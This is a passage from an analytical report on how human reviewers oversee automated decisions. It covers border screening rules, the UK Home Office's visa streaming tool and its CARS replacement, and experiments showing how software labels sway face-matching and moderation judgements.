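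An analyst who reviews a hit can learn a lot about the passenger but can learn very little about the rule from files like these. The woman with the indirect route to Toronto may have no sister to explain it, but whether that should count against her depends on how often smugglers take such routes and how often other people do. If the agency built the rule from a handful of arrests, the rule may describe only the people officers happened to arrest. NSIRA warns that this can contribute to confirmation bias, since officers who keep examining similar travellers will occasionally find something and may take it as proof that the rule works.

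NSIRA found that the national security scenarios, taken together, disproportionately affected one profile of passenger, which the published report withholds. An analyst handling one hit at a time could easily miss this pattern because each scenario had its own mix of conditions. The agency had no demographic breakdown of the people it selected, and the analysts had received no specific training on human rights.

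In the government response that NSIRA published, the agency promised to document the information that justifies each condition and to continue its annual reviews of scenarios. These steps should make bad rules easier to spot, though a fully documented rule can still predict badly.

Having people do more of the selection wouldn't necessarily help. Canadian analysts also select passengers by hand, choosing flights that seem risky and then reading the passenger lists. They work from what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model" of a high-risk traveller. By Wagner's criteria this is a clear improvement, because the analyst chooses whom to investigate without a software suggestion.

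But the analysts didn't consistently record why they chose someone, so NSIRA couldn't verify that the manual selections complied with customs law. It could verify this for the scenarios, which were written down and could be examined. In a sample of 59 targets that began with a manual selection, NSIRA could clearly infer a terrorism offence or serious transnational crime in only 29. Wagner's list covers what the reviewer can know and do, but a traveller who wants to challenge a stop also needs a record of the reasons.

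### Gates and travel authorisations

Most travellers produce no hit, and they increasingly cross the border without speaking to an officer. An automated passport gate compares the photograph stored in the passport's chip with a live picture of the traveller and checks the passport details against databases. The gate opens if the pictures match and the databases return no hit; otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer. One officer usually supervises several gates.

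Like a content moderator, an officer watching several automated border gates sees only a selection of cases. A person checks travellers whom a gate wrongly rejects, but an impostor whom it wrongly accepts gets through unless the officer happens to notice something while also watching the other gates.

Automating the control desk also makes earlier screening more important. According to NSIRA, the introduction of self-service kiosks at Canadian airports gave officers fewer chances to observe and talk to arriving passengers. As a result, the border agency came to rely more on booking data.

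The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began a phased rollout in October 2025, automates another part of the officer's work. It replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints. Officers used to count days from the stamps to check whether someone had overstayed. The system now does this calculation, and an officer must deal with any traveller it marks as an overstayer.

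ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, will move another decision to the days before the journey. The EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. Software will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk rules. If it finds no hit, it will grant the authorisation without human involvement.

If there is a hit, staff at a central unit in Frontex will check whether the data really match the applicant. If they confirm the match or can't rule it out, an official in a member country will decide on the application. The ETIAS regulation forbids that official to refuse automatically because of a risk rule and requires an individual assessment.

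Software can approve an application by itself, but only an official can refuse one. This protects applicants from a fully automated refusal, but it also means officials see only the applicants the system has flagged, so they are poorly placed to judge how many ordinary travellers have the same features.

### Britain's contactless border

The British government plans to go further and build a "contactless" border, with most checks completed before the traveller arrives. Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* that the Home Office had not yet decided how this border would operate. He saw little sign that anyone had considered whether officers would still need to talk to travellers, and his first recommendation was to decide what should happen at the physical border.

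Officers currently rely a good deal on questioning travellers about why they have come, which the Home Office calls intentions testing. In 53 per cent of the refusals with a recorded reason, the officer was not satisfied that the traveller was a genuine visitor. In another 12 per cent, the traveller lacked a required visa, and in 9 per cent, an acceptable passport or identity document. Software could catch many of the people without the right documents before they travel, but it is much harder to see how it would detect a tourist who can't name any place he plans to visit.

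This is some of the better evidence that border officers do more than confirm flags, but Tuckett doesn't say how many of these interviews began because of something on the officer's screen. Refusals are also very rare. In 2025 Britain refused and sent back 18,279 people, or 0.03 per cent of the 59 million arrivals who weren't British. Even that total includes stowaways and people who chose to go home before an officer had decided.

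Officers told the inspectors that automation would reduce intentions testing and make the border less secure. Many also suspected that its real purpose was to cut jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses. But the Home Office's own analysis partly supports them. Many visitors who don't need a visa must now obtain an electronic travel authorisation before travelling to Britain, and the Home Office concluded that the authorisation would probably do little to detect known threats and might make unknown ones harder to identify. It told Tuckett that it was still studying the effect of reduced intentions testing, and that the related systems and jobs were at the design stage.

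Existing border checks do not always allow careful human judgement either. Some officers said that when queues built up, managers pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to question further. This pressure is the reverse of what Wagner describes, because the officer has her own suspicion and abandons it.

Officers also repeatedly told the inspectors that outdated records of past immigration problems were causing unnecessary stops, a complaint that fits Wagner's account better. In October 2025 the Home Office had set out a process for removing such records, but few officers seemed to know about it. An officer who suspects that a record is out of date and stops the traveller anyway is following the record much as Wagner describes, although Tuckett gives no count of how often this happens.

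As checks move to the start of the journey, airline staff take on some of the work. The Home Office can forbid an airline to carry certain people, and airlines risk financial penalties if they bring in passengers without the right permission. Lawyers and campaign groups told the inspectors about online immigration accounts that displayed the wrong status, such as showing a person with permanent residence as someone's dependant. They and the airlines worried that staff might be turning away the wrong people. The Home Office replied that it knew of no evidence of such concerns about its orders not to carry someone.

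An employee at a check-in desk in Lagos or São Paulo may refuse boarding because the screen shows no permission. She is closer to Wagner's rubber stamp than most border officers are, because she can't grant the permission herself and her employer may have to pay if she ignores the screen. If the record is wrong, the traveller never reaches the officer who might have corrected it. Her refusals aren't counted as refusals at the border, so that count could fall while more travellers with valid status are denied boarding.

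## How visa applications are sorted before an officer decides

Travellers who need a visa go through a sorting stage before they reach an airline desk or a border. Someone applying to visit Britain fills in an online form, then gives fingerprints and a photograph at an application centre run by a contractor. Home Office staff load the application into a casework system, and software sorts it before an officer decides. From 2015 to 2020 that software was called the streaming tool.

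### How the streaming tool rated applications

In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector described the tool as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a rating. Questions in such a tree might include whether the applicant has been to Britain before and, if so, whether she left on time. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after arrival.

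Green applications typically included evidence that the applicant had followed the rules before. Amber applications had thin or evenly balanced evidence. The Home Office described red applications as more likely to be refused because of the applicant's circumstances, so the rating was partly a forecast of the officer's own decision. The Istanbul office also had a "super green" rating for people who had been to Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances. These applications needed little or no judgement, so junior staff could decide them.

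Amber and red applications got extra checks, which the Home Office calls enrichment. An officer might verify a document, telephone the applicant's employer or interview a sponsor in Britain. Small changes to the tool could therefore affect applicants. In Croydon, temporarily deleting one question turned some green applications amber, so staff had to do more work on them even though the applicants' circumstances hadn't changed.

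By 2018 the tool had become a points system that gave each application a colour based on its total score. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, describes a database that scored each application on nationality, age, reason for travel and travel history, among other things. It also used 12 months of records on immigration harm linked to particular groups of applicants, and local risk profiles that could include a person's job or sponsor.

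The colour also influenced who made the decision. In Sheffield, junior officers took the green and amber applications from students and workers, and more senior officers took the red ones. New officers in Croydon started on green visit visas and gradually moved on to the others.

### Checking only the disagreements

Managers had to check an officer's decision to refuse a green application or grant a red one. In 2017 they did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, except as part of general quality assurance.

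Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 green applications, 20 of which should be refused. One officer reads them all and refuses those 20, which creates extra work because a manager has to review each refusal. The other grants all 1,000 without reading them. This triggers no reviews, so the checks miss the 20 wrong grants.

The rule on disagreements was still in force when Bolt's inspectors visited in 2019. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no extra check or adverse information had cast doubt on it. According to the guidance, "green cases should normally fall to be issued", and few would be refused if the tool was well maintained. An officer who read this could reasonably conclude that refusing a green application needed special justification.

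But the Home Office didn't always assume the tool was right. In the same guidance, it told managers not to set expected grant rates for each colour, because this might lead to unconscious bias. And when an internal review in 2018 found that officers were granting most of the red applications from India, it treated this as a problem with the software's ratings and concluded that the criteria for them "could be tighter".

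### The dispute over confirmation bias

The inspectors warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", particularly for green applications, which officers had to decide quickly. Staff told them that the rating was usually right but only a guide. But when the inspectors disputed some decisions in the files, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions. The managers' response is better evidence of the rating's influence than the staff's own account, although the inspectors don't say how often this happened.

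The Home Office rejected the inspectors' recommendation on confirmation bias. It said that streaming did not determine the decision, because officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules whatever its colour. It also said that a new system of checks, introduced in April 2017, included random sampling of green applications that officers had granted.

The second reply is better, because random checks could catch an officer who wasn't reading the files. The first doesn't really address the warning, because an officer can complete every required step and still favour evidence that fits the colour.

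Two years later the Home Office still called the colour an "indicative risk rating" that did not tell officers what to decide. Bolt was confident that officers didn't refuse red applications automatically, and he watched one grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence. He was less sure that officers considered every green application on its merits, because they worked fast, granted nearly all of them and had few managers to check the results. In each office the inspectors visited, some staff worried about relying too much on the tool and losing the skill of judging risk.

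The evidence for rubber-stamping therefore mostly concerns approved applications, which applicants have no reason to complain about. People with red ratings worried instead that an officer would examine their papers closely but be harder to convince.

### The alleged feedback loop

That worry led to a legal challenge in 2020 by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a campaign group that brings cases about technology. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for JCWI, the charity argued that the tool was racially discriminatory because it used nationality, and that it encouraged confirmation bias. JCWI also argued that the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop, in which officers were more likely to refuse people of "suspect" nationalities and the Home Office then used the high number of refusals to justify keeping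 those nationalities on its list.

A loop like this can arise even when officers are neither prejudiced nor lazy. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 50 in each group submit a forged bank statement. Officers verify every statement from the first country and catch 40 forgeries. They make only occasional checks on the second and catch 10. All 50 refusals are correct, but the first country has a refusal rate of 4 per cent and the second 1 per cent. If the Home Office uses these rates to set the next ratings, the first country looks four times as risky and gets even more checks.

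It is harder to say whether the streaming tool worked this way. The inspectors mostly describe its data as records of harm, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions. This loop affects those records less, because someone refused a visa can't overstay it. But the records still depend on whom the authorities look for. Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, said that immigration raids had targeted particular nationalities for decades (quoted in Statewatch 2020).

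The guidance for the 2018 version also lists previous refusals among the standard "building blocks" of streaming. This makes the campaigners' claim plausible, but the list doesn't show how much refusals affected the rating.

In a letter of 3 August 2020, government lawyers said that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and the suspension took effect on 7 August. Kelly, in *Home Office Scraps ‘Racist’ Visa Application Algorithm*, calls this the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision in Britain. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) shows, however, that the claimants got what they wanted without a judge ruling on the tool. The Home Office rejected the claim of racial discrimination, according to HuffPost. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the department admitted having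 a list of riskier countries but wouldn't name them.

The claimants might not have won on every point. British law lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of visa applicants of particular nationalities, and such an authorisation existed when the tool was in use. It was also easier for the Home Office to give way because few people were applying for visas during the pandemic.

### From risk to complexity

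The replacement sorts applications by complexity instead of risk. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, traces how it developed. In the first version, staff read each form and looked for four things:

- The applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10 per cent of their stated annual income.
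- The applicant, or whoever was paying, had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application that met at least three of these conditions was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. Any other application was "complex" and went to a more senior officer.

The four conditions did not include nationality, but in October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities whose applications could face closer examination, again with a minister's authorisation. The next month it moved the sorting to a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Officers also had to check applications against tables of telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details from earlier frauds.

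CARS checks for conditions like the original four and compares applications with risk profiles. A profile might describe first-time travellers of a listed nationality who work for a certain employer, if people matching that description have submitted forged bank statements. The inspectors obtained 42 active profiles, 41 of which routed applications as complex. These 41 covered 21 nationalities, and none relied on nationality alone.

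Some of the profiles were very specific, but others were broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that about 6 per cent of the matching applicants who received visas had later claimed asylum. The other 94 per cent had not, but future applications from people like them would still be routed as complex and probably take longer.

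The inspectors couldn't see how this profile would reduce the risk, since it didn't tell officers to make any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending an application to a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny. This is a reasonable defence but hard to reconcile with the idea that routing only allocates work.

The feedback loop is also still possible. The Home Office puts a nationality on the list because of its asylum claims or its refusals for deception, including false documents. These refusals are a narrower category than refusals in general, and a forged bank statement is evidence against the person who submitted it, but officers find more forgeries where they look for them. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had helped to send for extra checks. Those discoveries are a success for the tool, but they also add to the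 count of refusals for the nationalities already under scrutiny.

The Home Office was supposed to review the profiles regularly, but 13 had passed their review dates, some by more than a year. All had assessments of their effect on equality. The inspectors read ten of these assessments closely and found most of the analysis sound, though five cited Wikipedia for statistics and one linked to an article about the wrong nationality.

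### Who enters the data

CARS takes some information directly from the casework system. Junior staff called uploaders type in the rest, including the applicant's income, place of residence and employment status, and convert foreign salaries into pounds. Daily targets leave them little time for this. One uploader told the inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words."

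Uploaders can change who decides a case by leaving out information. A team leader in Liverpool had told them by email not to enter extra income from investments, friends or family. Suppose a woman earns £10,000 a year from her job and £5,000 from investments, and plans a trip costing £1,200. The trip costs 8 per cent of her full income but 12 per cent of her salary. If the uploader enters only her salary, she fails the affordability test, and if she has also never travelled, her application is classed as complex.

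The tool can also misread what uploaders give it. Some profiles refer to places, which CARS finds by searching the form for key words. One profile covered people born anywhere in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The inspectors doubted that anyone had entered the name of every town and village there, let alone every English spelling of each name.

Even so, when the inspectors took a random sample of 100 applications, they found that CARS had routed 96 correctly. It had routed three more correctly at first, but the inspectors thought staff should later have passed them to a senior officer. Only one had gone to the wrong grade of officer from the start.

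Some officers, however, told the inspectors that routing errors were increasing because of mistakes by uploaders, and one had "no faith" in the tool's output. Both accounts could be true. One error in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, which would mean several errors a day for a busy team. The sample also tested only whether CARS had followed its own criteria, not whether those criteria were good at identifying difficult cases.

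### Why junior officers grant or pass on

A junior officer with a non-complex application either grants the visa or passes the case to a senior officer as complex. The junior officer can't refuse it, much as software can't refuse a European travel authorisation. This rule, which the Home Office called "a sensible safeguard", is meant to have someone with more training judge the doubtful cases.

The safeguard costs applicants time. Neal's figures for applications received on 1 November 2022 show how long each group waited:

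| Routing | Applications | Took more than 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 7.5% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 48.0% |
| Passed on by a junior officer | 529 | 66.0% |

Junior officers passed on about 15 per cent of the applications that had started as non-complex, so they were clearly not approving everything they received. But passing on a file doesn't require much thought. One officer said that if an application matched three or so of the known risk indicators, the instinct was to send it on. In Liverpool, junior officers got no feedback on whether the cases they passed on were really complex, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

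At one office, junior officers' caution also affected other applicants. Staff who distributed the work noticed that junior officers kept passing applications from certain centres to senior officers. They began to ignore CARS for those centres and send non-complex applications straight to senior officers, contrary to policy. The junior officers no longer saw these files, so nobody would find out whether they had been too cautious at first.

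### Risk lists outside the tool

Officers also used risk information that never went through CARS. One office kept a shared digital notebook that the inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles. Some entries involved characteristics protected by equality law, and nobody had assessed their effect. Offices also kept their own lists of suspicious bank account numbers. At one office, officers had to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this rule.

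People had understandable reasons for keeping such lists. Intelligence staff said they had once proposed a profile supported by extensive data, but the managers of CARS had rejected it as too narrow. The notebook contained at least one official intelligence alert, about a threat that the inspectors considered real. But an applicant's chance of extra checks now depended partly on which office received the file.

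By Wagner's criteria, an officer with a private notebook is less of a rubber stamp than one who relies only on the software. But outsiders can't easily check the officer's reasons, as with the Canadian border analysts who chose passengers by hand.

Managers had also changed the order of the checks for one nationality. Under the policy, a file that matched a profile should have gone for possible checks before an officer decided. Instead, the officer decided first. Refusals stood without further checks, while files the officer decided to grant went to the checking team. A manager explained that the original profile had created too much work. The change made refusal the easier choice, and applicants whose documents might have passed a check could be refused without one.

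Neal recommended that the Home Office stop using the unofficial lists and build known risks into CARS. The Home Office accepted all five of his recommendations, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas*.

### British routing since 2023

Managers told Neal that they wanted to be "bolder" with CARS and treat more applications as non-complex. They seem to have done so. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the tool classed 21 per cent of visit visa applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. Neal's figures cover a single day in November, when the share was 42 per cent, not counting applications that junior officers passed on. The difference is large, but one day is a weak basis for comparison.

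The Home Office also uses CARS for marriage and family visas, family reunion, and some student visas. In July 2025 a minister signed an authorisation covering skilled workers, and officials were considering whether to use CARS to apply it.

The profiles are still based mainly on asylum claims and refusals for deception. They don't use data on overstaying, because the Home Office's records of who has left the country are too unreliable. This is a serious gap, since an officer deciding a visit visa application must judge whether the applicant will leave on time. The Home Office can't readily tell whether the people it routes as complex are more likely to overstay than other applicants.

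Officers and managers still insisted they considered each application on its merits. The inspectors agreed that CARS saved resources, but found that routing affected how much scrutiny an application received. They also thought some people would inevitably mistrust the system while the profiles remained secret, and asked for more openness.

### Canada and the Netherlands

Canada has automated part of the decision to approve a visa. In 2018 its immigration department began using a model based on past decisions to find routine visitor visa applications, at first only those filed online from China and India. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility, after which an officer checks for problems such as a criminal record. It can't refuse anyone, and officers decide in full the applications it doesn't approve. A British junior officer who grants a non-complex visa without reading the file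 adds little to the initial sorting, whereas Canada openly lets software approve eligibility.

The department introduced another tool, Chinook, which is built on Microsoft Excel, in the same year. Chinook copies information from the main casework system into a spreadsheet so that an officer can see many applications on one screen. It also helps draft refusal notes from standard wording. The department says that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, a tool that doesn't rate applicants can still influence officers, for example by making a refusal quicker to write. Applicants have challenged refusals made with Chinook in court.

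The Dutch foreign ministry's system was closer to the streaming tool. In April 2023 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed that the ministry had been profiling applicants for short-stay visas since 2015. The profiles used characteristics including nationality, gender and age, and applicants rated as high risk faced more intensive checks. The ministry's own data protection officer had urged it to stop.

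Like the Home Office, the ministry argued that an official still decided each application individually. Critics replied that an official who knows an applicant has been rated high risk won't read the file neutrally. Either government could test this by giving the same files to two groups of officers, showing the rating to only one group, and comparing their decisions.

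## How the screen shapes the reviewer's judgment

Psychologists have run a similar test with photographs of faces. They show people the same pairs, tell some of them that a computer classified a pair as the same person and others that it classified the pair as different people, and compare the answers. The results apply most directly to officers who supervise passport gates, and with more caution to moderators and visa caseworkers.

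Besides suggesting an answer, a screen can influence a reviewer by leaving out information that would change the decision or by highlighting one feature of a case, such as a keyword or a name. The system that fills the queue also controls the mix of cases, and a reviewer who has just cleared 200 harmless posts may read the next post differently from someone who has just removed 200 threats.

These influences need different remedies, because a moderator can at least try to ignore a suggested rule but can't take account of a conversation she never sees.

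### What a moderator sees

Platforms publish little about their review screens, so the example here is invented. Someone replies to a photograph of a wasps' nest with "Kill them all before they spread", and software flags the comment as possible incitement to violence. The moderator's screen shows the comment, the rule it may have broken, and buttons for removing it, leaving it up or passing it to a colleague. It doesn't show the photograph, so she can't tell from the screen that the comment is about wasps.

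The next comment is in Spanish, and the machine translation reads "I'm going to kill you". The translation is accurate, but Spanish speakers also say this jokingly to a friend who has forgotten their birthday. To tell a joke from a threat, the moderator would need to know how the two people usually talk to each other.

Sometimes the moderator can't see where the user lives. Stenzel and colleagues give the example of the OK hand emoji, which expresses approval in the United States but is offensive in Brazil. A moderator who sees only the emoji can't know which meaning the user intended.

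The suspected rule shown on the screen directs the reviewer's attention. If it is incitement, she may look for incitement, find none and overlook somebody's home address in the comment. If the menu has no button for "I can't tell without the thread", she has to guess or pass the case on, and the platform's records won't distinguish her guess from a confident decision.

This moderator is close to a rubber stamp by Wagner's criterion of access to information, even if she thinks hard about every comment. A link to the thread would help her with the wasps' nest, but more time wouldn't.

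Border screens can also highlight misleading information. Someone travelling on a borrowed passport will normally have a ticket in the name on the passport, so the names match even though the faces don't. In *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, people were more inclined to say that two faces matched when they had just seen two matching names. Matching pictures of objects had no such effect. People also leaned towards "match" after seeing two dates that differed. This is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about small shifts of this kind.

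### "Same" and "different"

Labels that give a verdict have received more study. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. They discarded the answers of 33 people who got two easy pairs of celebrities wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others saw a green "same person" label or an orange "different people" label next to each pair and were told that it came from a computer or, in another version, from a human.

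Each pair of faces had a "same" label in half of these booklets and a "different" label in the other half, so differences between the answers came from the labels, not the faces. The volunteers had no time limit.

| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The right-hand column matters more for border security because it shows how often an impostor would get through. A "same" label raised that rate by 8 percentage points compared with a "different" label. The volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the wrong "same" labels.

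A label could have this effect in two ways. It could distract people from the faces, so that they become worse at telling one person from two. Or it could change how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing such decisions, measures the two separately:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", F is the share of different-person pairs they call "same", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A higher c means they demand more resemblance before calling a pair "same".

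With a "same" label, z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) about −0.67, so d′ is 1.25 and c is 0.05. With a "different" label, d′ is 1.36 and c is 0.27. Most of the change is in the criterion, c, and that shift is clear. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not reduce people's attention to the faces, which is a little too confident, since d′ was somewhat lower with "same" labels and the margins of error were wide.

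This resembles confirmation bias more than carelessness. The average shift was modest, at 0.39 points on a seven-point scale of certainty, but Howard and colleagues reported a shift of a full step near the middle of the scale, enough to change "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match.

The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). A colleague's note on a file might therefore sway a caseworker as much as a software rating does. Replacing the software with a human who sorts the files wouldn't remove the problem.

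### Telling people to check

The labels in Maryland were right only half the time, while a passport gate is right far more often. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) tested conditions somewhat closer to those at a gate. An officer supervising gates may have to watch up to seven at once, with a screen that shows how well each traveller matches the passport photograph and warns of possible mismatches.

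Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments at the University of Kent, each with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair came with a label, which was right for 60 per cent of the pairs and wrong for 20 per cent. For the remaining 20 per cent it read "unresolved", as when an automated border gate gives no result and an officer has to decide.

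The first group was told to ignore the labels. The second group was told that most labels were right but some were wrong, so they should check each pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction | Pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
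| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

A reviewer who accepted every label would score 100 per cent when the labels were right and zero when they were wrong. The students' scores fell between these extremes. Those checking the labels rejected nearly half of the wrong "same" labels, but also 30 per cent of the correct "different" labels. Many of their disagreements with the computer were mistakes, so a high overrule rate would have been poor evidence of good oversight.

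Neither instruction appears to have protected people from wrong labels. In the table, the group told to check the labels was less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs than the group told to ignore them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the task, and during the first third they learned after each answer whether it was right. Wrong labels in the final third lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs showing the same person and by 39 points for pairs showing different people. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 30 answers, one from each student. But these students made significantly more errors on wrongly labelled pairs than those who had tried to ignore the labels.

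A long run of correct answers from the software seems to make the next wrong one harder for reviewers to catch. This is a problem for any organisation that hopes to make human review safer by improving its software, because better software makes fewer errors but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

A label also seems to influence people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. If posts work the same way, a suggested rule will influence moderators most on ambiguous posts, which are the ones platforms are most likely to send to a person.

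### Eight faces that software has chosen

Software can make a task harder without suggesting any answer. When someone applies for an Australian passport, face-recognition software compares the new photograph with those of existing passport holders and returns the closest matches. A staff member then checks whether any of them show the applicant under another name, which would suggest fraud.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real passport photographs to recreate the task of reviewing the software's matches. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that the software had picked from a database of more than a million, and had 18 seconds to choose one or say the applicant wasn't there. The applicant appeared in half of the lists.

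| Participants | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A participant who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the review staff, and would have caught no fraud. The staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better.

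The task was hard partly because the software was good at finding similar faces. White and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people made errors on about 30 per cent of lists of ten faces. The researchers in that experiment had compiled the lists by hand from a small collection of photographs taken on the same day. Software that searches a million faces can find eight strangers who look very like the applicant. The applicant's own earlier photograph may also be up to ten years old.

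White and colleagues suggest estimating the accuracy of the whole system by halving the software's score in benchmark tests. This is too crude, because the result depends heavily on how many lists contain the applicant. Half of them did in the experiment, but one estimate puts fraudulent applications at 1 in 400. Staff who know that fraud is rare would probably pick out a face less often than the participants did. They would then accuse fewer innocent applicants but miss more frauds.

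More encouragingly, the examiners picked the wrong face much less often than the other groups, though they were just as likely to miss an applicant who was there. There were only seven examiners, so it is hard to know whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made the difference.

### Do professionals behave like students?

White and colleagues tested people who do this work for a living. Howard and colleagues used paid volunteers, and Fysh and Bindemann used students, who faced no consequences for accepting a simulated impostor.

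Ordinary passport staff may be little better than novices at matching faces. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), working officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, without any software. They accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs and were no more accurate than students. However, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices, although those with longer service did worse.

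People who are equally good at comparing faces may not be equally swayed by labels. An officer who has seen a gate mistake a man for a woman, as British gates reportedly have, may trust it less than a student does, while one who has watched it work correctly for five years may trust it more. The label experiments show that a verdict on the screen can shift people's judgement, but not how much it shifts an officer's.

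### Explanations for moderators

The best evidence on working moderators concerns how a tool explains its flags. A generic explanation might name the rule against hate speech, while a structured one might mark the group a post attacks and the words that attack it. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested both types with professional moderators. The moderators often ignored the generic explanations, which did not affect their speed. Structured explanations shortened their decision time by 7.4 per cent.

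For a moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post, this would save about two seconds, or 37 minutes over 1,000 posts. She might be faster because a highlighted phrase helps her find the relevant part of a long post, which is an improvement. But she might also be faster because she stops reading there and misses a later sentence showing that the user was quoting someone else. To tell these apart, one would have to compare her accuracy when the explanation is right with her accuracy when it is wrong.

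*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares two forms of AI assistance, called XAI and EvalAI, in a related task. Its 450 participants acted as users reporting illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a language model gave them correct or wrong suggestions about which legal provision applied. The researchers expected that when the model was right, both forms would give similar accuracy and XAI would produce faster decisions. They also expected people to follow the model's errors less often with EvalAI.

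If that expectation is correct, a platform that chooses its review screen by speed alone will tend to choose the one that makes errors harder to notice. However, the participants were users who filed a single report, and the same experiment with professional moderators, who review posts all day, would be a better guide to moderators' work.

### When almost every case is harmless

The mix of cases can affect judgement even when the screen shows no suggestion. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Papesh and Goldinger showed this for faces in 2014. Mueller and colleagues report that participants in that study missed about 25 per cent of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were.

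In 1,000 pairs, reviewers would miss 125 of 500 impostors in the first case and about 50 of 100 in the second. They would miss fewer impostors in total, but each impostor would be about twice as likely to get through.

If nine in ten travellers are genuine, it makes sense for a border officer to require stronger evidence before calling one an impostor, because the officer will make fewer errors overall. But questioning a genuine traveller for ten minutes is usually a less serious mistake than admitting someone on a stolen passport.

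In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, including genuine matches when these were only 20 per cent of the total. A moderator whose queue consists mostly of real violations may therefore be too quick to remove the occasional harmless post.

Newer evidence is less clear. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 online volunteers pairs of faces along with a prediction from real software. Mismatches made up 50, 10 or 5 per cent of the pairs. When mismatches were rare, the volunteers were more inclined to answer "match", but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

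That is weak evidence against the effect, because one of the two blocks with rare mismatches contained only four of them and the other only two. Kokje and colleagues also point to a difference in procedure. Papesh and Goldinger told their participants after each answer whether it was correct, while participants in the studies that found no loss of accuracy got no such feedback. People who keep hearing that "match" was correct may develop the habit of giving that answer more quickly.

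### Does a flagged queue help?

A queue of flagged cases contains a larger share of real targets than the stream it came from, so reviewers should be less likely to miss them. In the earlier example with a million posts, 1 per cent of all posts broke a rule, but 20 per cent of those in the queue did. If a language model first clears half the queue, as in the later version of that example, the share rises to 39 per cent. On this count, Meta's plan to take easy cases away from moderators could improve their judgement of the rest.

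Passenger screening starts from a much lower base rate. In the example with a million passengers, flagging raised the share of real targets from 0.01 to 1.8 per cent, which is still far below the 10 per cent at which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces. The analogy is loose, since an analyst who searches databases for several minutes isn't comparing two photographs.

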